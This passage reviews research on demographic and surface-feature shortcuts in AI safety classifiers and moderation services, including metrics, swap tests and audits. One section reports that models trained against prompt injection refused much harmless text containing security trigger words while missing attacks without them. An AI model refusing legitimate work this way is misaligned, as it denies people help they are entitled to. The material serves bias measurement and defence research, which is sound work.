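Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English, compared with 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. It could flag nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English and still score well, presumably because the labelled collection contained so few inoffensive ones.

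The bias carried over to other tweets. The researchers ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had reported their own race, so they didn't have to guess it from dialect. Tweets by African American participants were 1.5 times as likely as those by white participants to be labeled "offensive".

The labels were part of the problem. In a separate experiment, different groups of crowdworkers rated the same 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Workers who saw only the text rated 42.5% of the tweets in African American English as offensive to someone, compared with 33.1% among workers who also saw the tweet's likely dialect and 30.1% among those who saw the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the labels depended on what workers knew about the speaker, and a classifier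 would have learned from whichever labels it was trained on.

The study by Sap and colleagues provides weaker evidence about cause than Jigsaw's. They showed bias in the data and in the classifiers, but they did not correct the labels or the balance of dialects and then retrain, so they did not show how much of the bias better data would remove. They also assumed that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

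#### Replication and doubts

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) independently reached a similar result in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a simple word-count classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and ran it on tweets by users whose language resembled that of Black or white Americans. In nearly every comparison, the classifiers flagged the Black-aligned tweets more often. One classified 17% of the Black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. Even the classifier trained on a dataset labelled by feminist and anti-racist activists flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned tweets.

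Particular words explain some of the difference, but apparently not all of it. One reclaimed slur was fifteen times as frequent in the Black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained it, most of the gaps narrowed and a few reversed. In one reversal, a classifier labelled 58% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, another classifier labelled the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as the white-aligned ones.

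Davidson and Bhattacharya, two of the same researchers, later examined the larger collection that Sap and colleagues had used. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) sorted about 75,000 of its tweets into 30 topics by vocabulary. Most topics had little connection with dialect. The link between African American English and the "abusive" label came mainly from one topic, casual cursing that often did not seem intended as abuse. A second topic, with more personal attacks and pornography, was if anything less common in African American English.

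This narrows the earlier finding without overturning it. Sap and colleagues had removed words from their data one at a time and found that almost all the correlations held. No single word was therefore responsible, but a cluster of curse words could be. Davidson and Bhattacharya also warn that the model that detects the dialect may rely on the same words that led people to label a tweet abusive, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is.

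Persona-conditioned data would avoid this measurement problem, because the developer knows which persona produced each prompt. But if a language model writes more swearing for its young Black personas than for its other personas, a classifier could still learn to treat the swearing, the dialect around it, or both as evidence of harm.

### When the harm is hard to see

Much red-team data consists of requests disguised to get past a model's defences. The disguise could make a classifier more likely to rely on a demographic shortcut. This is an inference, but the mathematics of training supports it.

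A classifier typically learns by reducing its loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If it already gives an openly harmful prompt a 99% probability of being harmful, treating "I'm a nurse" as further evidence of harm, with a likelihood ratio of 20, lowers the loss only from 0.010 to 0.0005. If a well-disguised prompt scores only 30% on its other content, the same evidence raises the score to 90% and cuts the loss from 1.20 to 0.11. Disguised prompts would therefore push the classifier much harder towards using the phrase.

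Research on images suggests that networks rely on a feature partly because it is easy to detect. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can pick it up. In its experiments with images and numerical data, deep networks relied on easy features more than was statistically justified, sometimes favoring them over more predictive ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a similar idea with pictures of birds whose backgrounds hint at the label, making the birds 40% smaller so that the shortcut would affect the model more. Like the small bird, a disguised request in a long prompt can be harder to detect than what surrounds it, such as a plain statement of the speaker's job or religion.

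The analogy is weak in one respect, because a disguise can add features that are themselves easy for a classifier to learn. For instance, storytelling terms were characteristic of the successful prompts from PersonaTeaming's generated users. A classifier trained on those prompts might learn to treat fiction as a sign of harm and make little use of the speaker's identity. That would also be a shortcut, but it would burden novelists more than any demographic group.

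### Would a large pretrained model resist?

The classifiers in the Wikipedia and Twitter studies had learned little about language before training. A modern guardrail is often built from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, in which nurses and Muslims mostly appear in ordinary contexts. That model can also recognise many harmful requests before any safety training, so it can rely less on identity as a clue. These are reasons to expect some resistance to the shortcut, although no study has tested this on persona-written red-team data.

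Evidence from other tasks suggests that a model's resistance to misleading correlations depends on its training data containing some counterexamples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. Pretrained models handled misleading correlations better than models trained from scratch because they generalised from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, the pretrained models did just as badly.

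In the worked example, the counterexamples are the 100 harmless prompts from nurses. A pretrained model might learn enough from those 100 to avoid flagging harmless prompts from real nurses, in which case the predicted jump to 73% would be far too high. A developer who takes every harmless prompt from a collection without personas might have no counterexamples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes an extreme case, with restaurant reviews instead of prompts. The researchers kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. The model learned to predict that a review was positive if it mentioned ambiance.

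Pretrained models also differ in how much they rely on surface patterns in the same training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same sentence pairs and identified surface patterns associated with particular labels. They then edited each pattern out of a text without changing its meaning and checked whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. In a sentiment task, they found patterns in the data but no sign that the models used them. An imbalance in a training set is therefore a reason to test the classifier for a shortcut, not proof that it has learned one.

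Small imbalances can matter too. Gardner and colleagues gave pretrained models single-word inputs and compared words that were statistically tied to a label with words that weren't. The tied words included "for" and "to", which are only slightly more frequent under one label but occur very often. For ALBERT, the tied words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the other words did. For RoBERTa, trained on a different dataset, the difference was about 2 points. One-word inputs are artificial, and the effect in a full sentence is probably smaller.

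Pretraining could also work against some groups, though this too is an inference. A model that has learned a stereotype linking a group with crime might need fewer unbalanced examples to start treating that identity as evidence of harm, and more counterexamples to stop. If so, the same imbalance in the data would produce a stronger shortcut for some identities than for others.

### Shortcuts from training on attacks

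Two studies from 2026 are closer to the case of red-team data. They examined language models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Even though the models were pretrained, they learned to react to superficial features of the attacks.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave the models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. In attack data, the malicious part often comes late, and the trained models were more likely to refuse the second question. In the worst case for Llama 3, the refusal rate for second questions rose from 4% before the defence training to 90% after it. The trained model refused 6% of first questions.

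Their other test bears more directly on safety classifiers because it covered five guard models that screen prompts. The researchers ran the guards on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then ran them again with those words removed. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 53.9% of the prompts with the words and 23.8% without them. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 11.5% and 1.7%. One of the five flagged about 87% of these harmless prompts either way. The drop in flags shows that the guards reacted to the words. The test doesn't show what in their training caused this, because the researchers did not retrain the guards on different data.

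Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested defence-trained agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Before the training, the original Llama 3 and Mistral models refused none of the harmless test material, which was technical documentation that used security terms legitimately. After it, they refused between 25% and 71%, depending on the model and the training method. The share of difficult attacks that Llama 3 caught also fell, from 83% to between 27% and 37%. Li and Zhao attribute both failures to trigger words, saying that the models refused harmless text that contained them and missed attacks that didn't.

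The refusal figures come from only 61 harmless texts, and trigger words may not explain all of the refusals. The same trained models also failed at the first step of 46% to 77% of ordinary tasks, before they had read any outside material, so the training had damaged them more generally. Meta SecAlign was an exception, refusing only 0.2% of harmless texts. That figure is too small to have come from a set of 61, so its test must have differed from the others. Its result suggests that training against attacks need not produce as many false alarms as it did in the other models.

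Li, Yu and colleagues point to a lack of harmless examples that resemble attacks, and persona-written red-team data can lack them too. A classifier may be less likely to learn a shortcut from identity markers than from trigger words. Security terms have some real connection with attacks, but a speaker's religion has almost none, and a pretrained model may already have learned this. Neither study tested identity markers.

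## How can a test detect a demographic shortcut and trace it to the training data?

Anyone who can see a classifier's scores can test it for a demographic shortcut. Tracing the shortcut to persona-written attacks is harder, because pretraining or biased labels could have produced the same behaviour. Most published measures only detect shortcuts. To find the cause, a developer has to retrain the classifier on different data and test it again.

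### False positive rates by group

For a group *g*, the false positive rate is

FPR(*g*) = flagged harmless texts that mention *g* / all harmless texts that mention *g*

and the gap between two groups is the difference between their rates. To cover many groups with one number, Dixon and colleagues summed each group's gap from the overall rate, a measure that *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, calls the false positive equality difference. If the overall rate is 5% and three groups have rates of 4%, 5% and 12%, the total is 1 + 0 + 7 = 8 points. The total alone doesn't reveal that one group accounts for nearly all of it.

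Any such gap depends on the threshold. Suppose four harmless questions each come in two versions, one from a Methodist and one from a Muslim. The classifier scores the Methodist versions 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and it scores each Muslim version 0.15 higher.

| Threshold | FPR, Methodist | FPR, Muslim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.50 | 0% | 25% | 25 points |
| 0.42 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

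The bias is the same in every row, but a developer who tests only at 0.60 will find none. A threshold can also make a trivial difference look enormous. If every Methodist version scored 0.49 and every Muslim version 0.51, a threshold of 0.50 would produce rates of 0% and 100%.

### Measures without a threshold

To avoid this problem, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, built their measures on AUC, which needs no threshold. They divide the test set into texts that mention a group and "background" texts that don't. Here is an invented example:

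| | Harmless texts | Harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Mention the group | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.95 |

Each measure is the share of harmful–harmless pairs that the classifier puts in the right order:

- **Subgroup AUC** uses only texts that mention the group. All four pairs are in order, so it is 1.00. A low value would mean that the classifier can't tell harmful from harmless within the group.
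- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmful background texts with harmless texts that mention the group. The harmless text at 0.70 outscores the harmful one at 0.60, so three of four pairs are in order and the value is 0.75. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background texts with harmful texts that mention the group. It is 1.00 here. A low value points to false negatives.

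The ordinary AUC over all eight texts is 0.94, which barely hints at a problem. A strong demographic shortcut would typically produce the pattern in this example, a low BPSN AUC with high subgroup and BNSP AUCs. Borkan and colleagues found that pattern in the first version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. On template sentences, the subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.00, but the BPSN AUC was 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not.

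These AUCs react only when scores overlap. If a classifier raises every harmless text about a group from 0.1 to 0.3 and all harmful texts score above 0.6, all three stay at 1.00. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which for harmless texts is

1/2 − P(a random background text scores higher than a random text that mentions the group)

An equality gap of zero means no consistent difference, and 0.5 means that every text about the group scores higher than every background text. In the Methodist and Muslim example, with the Methodist versions as background, the Methodist score is higher in 3 of the 16 possible pairs, or 0.19. The gap is therefore 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. For sentences containing "black", Perspective's first version had a nearly perfect BPSN AUC of 0.99 but an equality gap of 0.26.

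The equality gap measures how often one group scores higher, not by how much. If every text about one group scored 0.51 and every text about the other scored 0.49, the gap would reach its maximum of 0.5 even though the difference is trivial. A classifier that scored some texts about a group far too high and others far too low could have a gap near zero.

All these measures need correct labels, and they compare groups using different texts. If the harmless texts about one group contain more swearing, that group's scores will be higher even without a shortcut. The GLM model's excess false positives on statements about Black people fell by about half when researchers held the sentence constant.

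### Swapping the identity

A swap test holds the sentence constant by design. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, replaced one identity word with another and measured the change in score. For a text *x* with score *f*(*x*), the counterfactual gap is

gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| over all swapped versions *x′*

Their baseline toxicity classifier scored five versions of "Some people are ___" as follows:

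| gay | Muslim | Jewish | Christian | straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Starting from the "gay" version, the differences are 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, so the gap is their average, 0.78. Across a test set of short non-toxic comments from an internet forum, this classifier's average gap was 0.14.

Because the formula uses absolute values, it doesn't show which group the classifier treats worse. The "straight" version has a gap of 0.42 even though its own score is fine.

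The gap also misses a penalty that applies equally to every identity. Garg and colleagues trained another classifier with all the listed identity words replaced by one placeholder, so its gap for those words was zero by construction. It scored "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61 each, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. Persona-conditioned data could easily produce this kind of error if only the attacks contain self-introductions. Swapping "Methodist" for "Muslim" would not reveal the error, so a swap test should include a version with no identity.

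A swap test can also reveal a shortcut when the groups' false positive rates are equal. Suppose only Muslims in a test set ask about recipes, only Methodists ask about medicines, and the classifier passes every question. Both groups have a false positive rate of zero, but the classifier might still flag the medicine question if a Muslim asked it, which only a swap would reveal.

#### When a swap is invalid

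A swap measures bias only if the correct label stays the same and the new text still makes sense. It can fail in several ways:

| What changes | Original | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "I painted the door black." | "I painted the door Asian." |
| Correct label | "That's so gay." | "That's so straight." |
| Fit with the context | "My Muslim friend went to mosque." | "My Hindu friend went to mosque." |

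Garg and colleagues use the second pair to illustrate an asymmetric counterfactual. People use "gay" as an insult but don't use "straight" that way, so a classifier should score the two differently. They expected such cases to be more common among toxic comments, which often depend on a stereotype about one particular group, so they analysed non-toxic comments separately. Some asymmetric cases remain among the non-toxic comments. They note that replacing "black" with "white" in a harmless mention of "black power" changes its meaning.

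Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) give a subtler example in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*. Asking for a cool LGBTQ+ bar is harmless, but asking for a cool straight bar can sound exclusionary. Grammar is also a problem, because a classifier could react to odd phrasing, such as "a member of the latinos" in one of their published test prompts, rather than to the group.

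Swapping the asker's identity is usually safer than swapping the target's because it doesn't change the correct label, apart from exceptions such as a minor's age. But the new text may still make no sense, for example if "Methodist" replaces "Muslim" in "I'm a Muslim, how do I stay hydrated during Ramadan?"

#### Dialect and topic

Swapping identity words can't detect a classifier's reaction to dialect, because both versions of the prompt are in the same dialect. Suppose a simple additive classifier adds 1.5 to the log-odds of harm for African American English and 0.2 for the word "Black". Replacing "Black" with "white" removes the 0.2, but the 1.5 is in both scores and cancels out when they are compared. The test therefore measures only the 0.2 and misses the much larger effect of dialect. Similarly, if a persona's religion has shaped the topic of a prompt, swapping the name of the religion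 leaves the topic unchanged, so the test misses any reaction to the topic.

To test for reliance on dialect, a developer can use pairs that express the same request in two dialects, but rewriting a whole sentence risks changing more than the dialect. Another option is to compare error rates on naturally occurring texts, as Sap and colleagues did with tweets, but these texts can also differ in more than dialect. Human annotators can catch identity references that word lists miss. Borkan and colleagues had people label the identities mentioned in 450,000 online comments, which captured phrases such as "same-sex marriage". They found more bias in Perspective on these comments than on template sentences.

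### Counterfactually balanced test sets

Sturman and colleagues, mostly at Google, adapted swap testing to the prompts that guardrails receive. They had a language model rewrite examples from OpenAI's public moderation dataset to mention other groups and adjust the context to fit, so that a Muslim friend at a mosque became a Hindu friend at a temple. They also had a language model write new prompts with a blank for the group, which they filled with different races, religions, genders and sexual orientations.

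Each new version kept the original's label. A language model then checked whether each one was grammatical, made sense in context and still fit its label, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. They removed only 43 of about 16,000 prompts. Either invalid swaps were rare or the check missed many of them. The phrase "member of the latinos" remained in the data, which suggests that the check missed at least some.

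When every group appears in the same set of sentences, a difference between group averages can no longer come from a difference in what the texts are about. Sturman and colleagues use two measures that need no threshold:

- **Average counterfactual variance** takes each set of texts that differ only in identity, computes the variance of their scores, and averages over all *N* sets: ACV = (1/*N*) Σ Var(*Cᵢ*).
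- **Sliced average** is the mean score for one group's texts with a given correct label, such as all harmless texts that mention Muslims.

Suppose one harmless question scores 0.22 for a Methodist and 0.57 for a Muslim, and another scores 0.10 and 0.20 respectively. The variances are 0.0306 and 0.0025, so the average counterfactual variance is about 0.017. The sliced averages are 0.16 for Methodists and 0.39 for Muslims. The variance shows that identity affects the scores, and the sliced averages show which group's scores are higher.

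The variance is hard to interpret alone. If a developer halved every score and the threshold, the classifier would make the same decisions, but its variance would fall by 75%. Sturman and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures to compare models, and they used them to guide their attempt to reduce bias.

In the conference slides for the paper, Joshi, Sturman and colleagues (2024) show how large a hidden difference can be. "Lucas is a wonderful asian man" scored 0.00036, and the same sentence with "black" scored 0.19. The scores came from Detoxify, an openly available classifier whose outputs the team fed into their own system. Neither sentence would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5, but the change in log-odds is about 6.5, more than twice the 3.0 that "I'm a nurse" added in the worked example with a likelihood ratio of 20. A neural network doesn't simply add such shifts together,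 so the same word might have less effect in a borderline prompt, but it would be worth testing the word there.

The new prompts are themselves persona-conditioned data. The instructions for both harmful and harmless prompts require the language model to add a persona, which is unusual, but only those for harmless prompts require it to avoid the first and second person. The blank is filled with the group that a prompt is about, so the test set is better suited to measuring bias about the target's identity than about the author's.

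### HateCheck's functional tests

A single bias score doesn't show what a classifier gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where each test checks one ability. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short English texts. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, such as threats or slurs, and the other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as reclaimed slurs or replies that quote an insult to condemn it.

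The most relevant tests for a demographic shortcut contain neutral statements ("We are a group of [identity]") and positive ones ("I love [identity]"). Seven groups appear equally often in the templates. The researchers kept a text only if at least four of five annotators agreed with its intended label.

The language model BERT was trained separately on the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had studied. The version trained on the smaller collection flagged 79% of the neutral identity statements as hateful, and the other version flagged 41%. A developer has to check both for harmless statements that are wrongly flagged and for hateful texts that are missed. SiftNinja, a commercial system, flagged none of the neutral or positive identity statements, but it caught only 9% of the hateful texts.

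Passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks that weakness. HateCheck also uses short statements, which are unlike a chatbot request that mentions the user is a nurse, and its seven groups don't include occupations. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages but leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. A guardrail developer could apply HateCheck's method to harmless requests, with separate tests for a stated religion, a stated job and a dialect.

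Comparing the two BERT models also gives some evidence about causes, because they had the same architecture but different training data. On sentences that differed only in the group mentioned, the model trained on the smaller collection was right 35% of the time for women and about 70% for every other group. The other model did worst on disabled people, at 37%. The training data evidently affected which groups the models got wrong, but the collections differ in size, content and labelling, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

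### UNMASK

The tests so far require someone to guess which identities matter. UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches the training data for candidates and then checks whether the classifier uses them:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
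2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that go with a particular label, provided the association also holds in a separate part of the data.
3. The program checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some texts without changing the correct label. A second model checks the edit, and the program records how far the predicted probability of the label falls.

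If an edit lowers the predicted probability of "toxic" from 70% to 25%, the change is −45 points. The classifier is considered to use a pattern if removing it lowers the probability by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Because the edit removes the pattern instead of replacing one group with another, this test could also detect a penalty that applies to every identity.

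Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, with about 269,000 training examples. The language model proposed 1,695 patterns, and the filters reduced them to ten. Six of the ten contained words for groups defined by race, religion or sexual orientation, although nobody had told the program to look for identity. The program found no pattern for men or women. Removing the six patterns lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points in BERT and 43 to 51 in RoBERTa.

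Those figures are upper limits, because when a comment matched several patterns, the edits removed them together. A comment that lost the word "Muslim" may have lost "stupid" as well. In a stricter test on BERT that removed one pattern at a time, all six identity patterns still had a significant effect. One reviewer checked 50 of the edited comments and judged that the label was still correct for 49.

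The falls can't be read as false positive rates, since many of the edited comments may have been toxic. UNMASK also doesn't show whether a pattern is a legitimate sign of harm. The largest effect, 67 points in BERT, came from derogatory words such as "idiot", which are part of what makes a comment toxic. The method doesn't cover style or topic, because every pattern must be a line of code.

The study's closest match to guardrail data is the safety section of RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. The researchers searched this section for patterns but had no model to test. The ten patterns they list involve apologies, refusals, numbers and layout, and none involves demographic groups.

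UNMASK can show that a pattern exists in the training data and that the classifier reacts to it. It can't show that the pattern caused the reaction, because BERT might have associated some groups with hostility before it was trained on CivilComments. Borkan and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Perspective offers a hint of causation. Jigsaw had added harmless training text for some identity words but not for others, and the groups for which Perspective didn't improve on short comments, such as Black and Asian people, had received no additional text. But Jigsaw chose the words for their imbalance, so the groups also differed in other ways.

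### A four-arm experiment

A developer could isolate the effect of personas by training the same classifier four times from the same starting point:

| Arm | Harmful training prompts | Harmless training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No persona | No persona |
| Harmful-only | Persona | No persona |
| Balanced | Persona | Same personas in the same proportions |
| Swapped | Persona, with identities reassigned at random | No persona |

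Comparing the harmful-only arm with the plain arm would measure the effect of personas when only attackers have them. The balanced arm would show whether that imbalance is responsible, because it has as many personas among its attacks as the harmful-only arm. The swapped arm would separate two possible shortcuts, because randomly reassigning personas breaks any link between specific groups and kinds of attack, while every self-introduction in the training data still comes from an attacker.

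Everything else should stay the same across the arms, including the underlying requests, the labels, the number of examples and their typical length. The same language model should rewrite every prompt, with or without a persona, or the classifier could learn to recognise machine-written text instead of identity. If the developer keeps only successful attacks, the requests will differ between arms, so it would be better to keep the failed attacks too.

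*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest published equivalent. It compares classifiers trained with and without label-flipping edits, small changes that turn a sexist or hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse, on posts containing identity words. For a BERT model that detects sexism, training on the edits raised the false positive rate from 16% to 37% but lowered the false negative rate from 64% to 33%. Part of the rise in false positives may be because the classifier flags more posts of every kind.

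To avoid that ambiguity, the developer could give each arm its own threshold, chosen so that it flags 2% of harmless prompts without personas. All four classifiers then take the same harmless requests with personas added. With invented results:

| Arm | FPR without personas | FPR with personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Harmful-only | 2% | 14% | 12 points |
| Balanced | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
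| Swapped | 2% | 13% | 11 points |

The plain arm's 1 point is the classifier's reaction to personas without any persona training. Subtracting it leaves 11 points caused by putting personas only on attacks. In this example, balancing removes most of the effect, and swapping removes little because the classifier has learned to associate self-introductions in general with attacks. A real experiment would also report the share of harmful prompts that each arm misses and the rates for each group, since swapping might narrow the differences between groups without lowering the average.

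Some test prompts should contain an introduction with no demographic content, such as "I'm a keen cyclist". If the harmful-only classifier flags these as often as prompts with demographic introductions, it has learned to react to personal introductions in general, not to demographic groups. Other prompts should suggest identity only through dialect or a surname. Real people should write some of the prompts, because a classifier might react to a language model's caricature of a group rather than to how its members write.

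The test should also include identities that never appear in training. If no training persona was Sikh, a shortcut based on particular words will not affect Sikhs, but one based on religion or self-description will. Garg and colleagues held out some identity words when they trained a classifier to give similar scores to texts whose identity words had been swapped. The gap in scores fell from 0.14 to 0.002 for the words in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for the held-out words.

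The experiment would need about 1,100 harmless prompts in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same requests in both conditions could reduce that number. Training each arm several times, as Dixon and colleagues did, would show how much of a difference is due to chance.

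## Do current moderation systems flag harmless text because of identity?

Several widely used moderation services flag harmless text more often when it mentions certain groups. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found this gap for gay people, Muslims, Jews and others, although its size depends heavily on the service and the test. When researchers changed only the name of the group, a smaller gap often remained. None of the audits shows whether persona-written training data contributed to these gaps.

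### Wrongful flags at five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. They tested the services between March and August 2024 on four labelled datasets. CivilComments contains fairly long online comments, HateXplain contains short posts with explicit abuse, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied stereotypes. ToxiGen consists largely of statements a language model generated about groups.

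These are the shares of harmless texts that each service flagged:

| Service | ToxiGen | CivilComments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

Every service did worst on HateXplain, so no single false positive rate describes any of them. A service with a low false positive rate can also miss most hateful text. Perspective flagged almost none of ToxiGen's harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, many of which express contempt without a slur or a group's name. Its AUC on the same texts was 83%, which suggests a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful statements.

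The rates for individual groups were sometimes extreme. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jews. Half of the 400 were harmless, so the service must have flagged at least 185 of those 200.

Part of this may come from the design of Google's service, which scores each text in 16 categories, including "Religion & Belief", "Health" and "Politics". A high religion score for a harmless sentence about Jews correctly describes its topic, and is a false positive only if someone treats that category as a type of harm. Hartmann and colleagues listed all 16 categories in their configuration and used the highest score among those they judged relevant, so some of Google's apparent errors may be topic labels.

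#### Swapping the group's name

To separate the effect of a group's name from the rest of the text, the researchers replaced 34 identity words with counterparts from a dominant group, such as "Christian" for "Muslim". They made about 25,700 pairs from Jigsaw's template sentences and 9,200 from HateXplain. The average scores for one template show how modest most differences were:

| Sentence | Score | Dominant-group version | Score |
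|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 |
| Being Jewish is fun | 0.40 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 |
| Being LGBTQIA+ is fun | 0.31 | Being straight is fun | 0.25 |
| Being Black is fun | 0.31 | Being white is fun | 0.33 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | Being white is fun | 0.33 |

The word "gay" had a much larger effect, raising scores by 0.24 on average compared with its counterpart. That is enough to move a text from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised scores by only 0.05 on average.

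Amazon's service showed the strongest penalties, which were for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's showed the weakest overall. The differences were generally larger on harmless sentences than on hateful ones, whose already high scores had less room to rise.

Sentences about Latino people mostly scored lower than the matching versions about white people. This result is hard to interpret because "latino" was replaced with "white man", which changes more than ethnicity.

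#### What the wrongly flagged texts contain

Hartmann and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrongful flag, using SHAP, which hides different words and records how the score changes. For Google's service on ToxiGen, 26 of the 50 most influential groups of words were identity terms. Words loosely associated with a group, such as "Israeli", also pushed scores up.

Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged texts and sorted them by type. The table gives some of the types as shares of each service's sampled errors:

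| Type of text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic without endorsement | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Counter-speech, which criticises or opposes hate | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
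| Hateful after all, in the coders' view | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

Neutral mentions of a group are the error type closest to a demographic shortcut, and they make up a substantial minority of the errors at every service except Perspective. The researchers assigned a text to this type if SHAP highlighted only the group's name and the rest of the text was neutral, so the figures depend on how well SHAP explains the scores. Some of the supposed false positives were probably correct flags, as the last row shows.

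### Different groups, different reasons for a flag

A single harm score doesn't show which kind of harm a service flagged. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) compared the harm categories. They tested Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Llama Guard, and Claude with Anthropic's own moderation prompt. Their data included about 544,000 comments, tweets and forum posts, and about 24,000 texts like those people might produce with a chatbot, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes.

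Text related to disability was more likely than other text to be wrongly scored or flagged for self-harm. Text about sexual orientation, whether gay or straight, was more likely to be wrongly flagged for sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions for hate. Disability also triggered Google's "Health" category, and non-Christian religions triggered its "Religion & Belief" category, but these categories may again be topic labels.

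If persona-written attacks link particular identities to particular harms, a classifier trained on them could learn similar links. A test for shortcuts should therefore record the harm category of each flag as well as the overall score.

#### How large the gaps were

The main measure in this audit is a group's false positive rate divided by the rate for the whole dataset. A ratio of 2 means that the service wrongly flagged text related to the group twice as often as harmless text in general. For comments, tweets and forum posts, the three systems that return yes-or-no flags had these ratios:

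| Text related to | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| Christianity | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| White people | 2.04 | 2.33 | 1.97 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.25 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

OpenAI's service flagged 12,880 of 29,117 harmless texts related to non-Christian religions (44%), compared with about 20% of harmless texts overall.

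Texts about white people have some of the highest ratios in this table, so a simple penalty on minorities doesn't explain the pattern. The subject matter is a likely reason. The researchers read 50 of each system's wrongful flags from this data, and 42 of the 50 from OpenAI's service concerned politics. Biased speech against a named group appeared in 23 of OpenAI's 50 and 18 of Llama Guard's. The dataset labels those texts as harmless, but a moderator could reasonably disagree.

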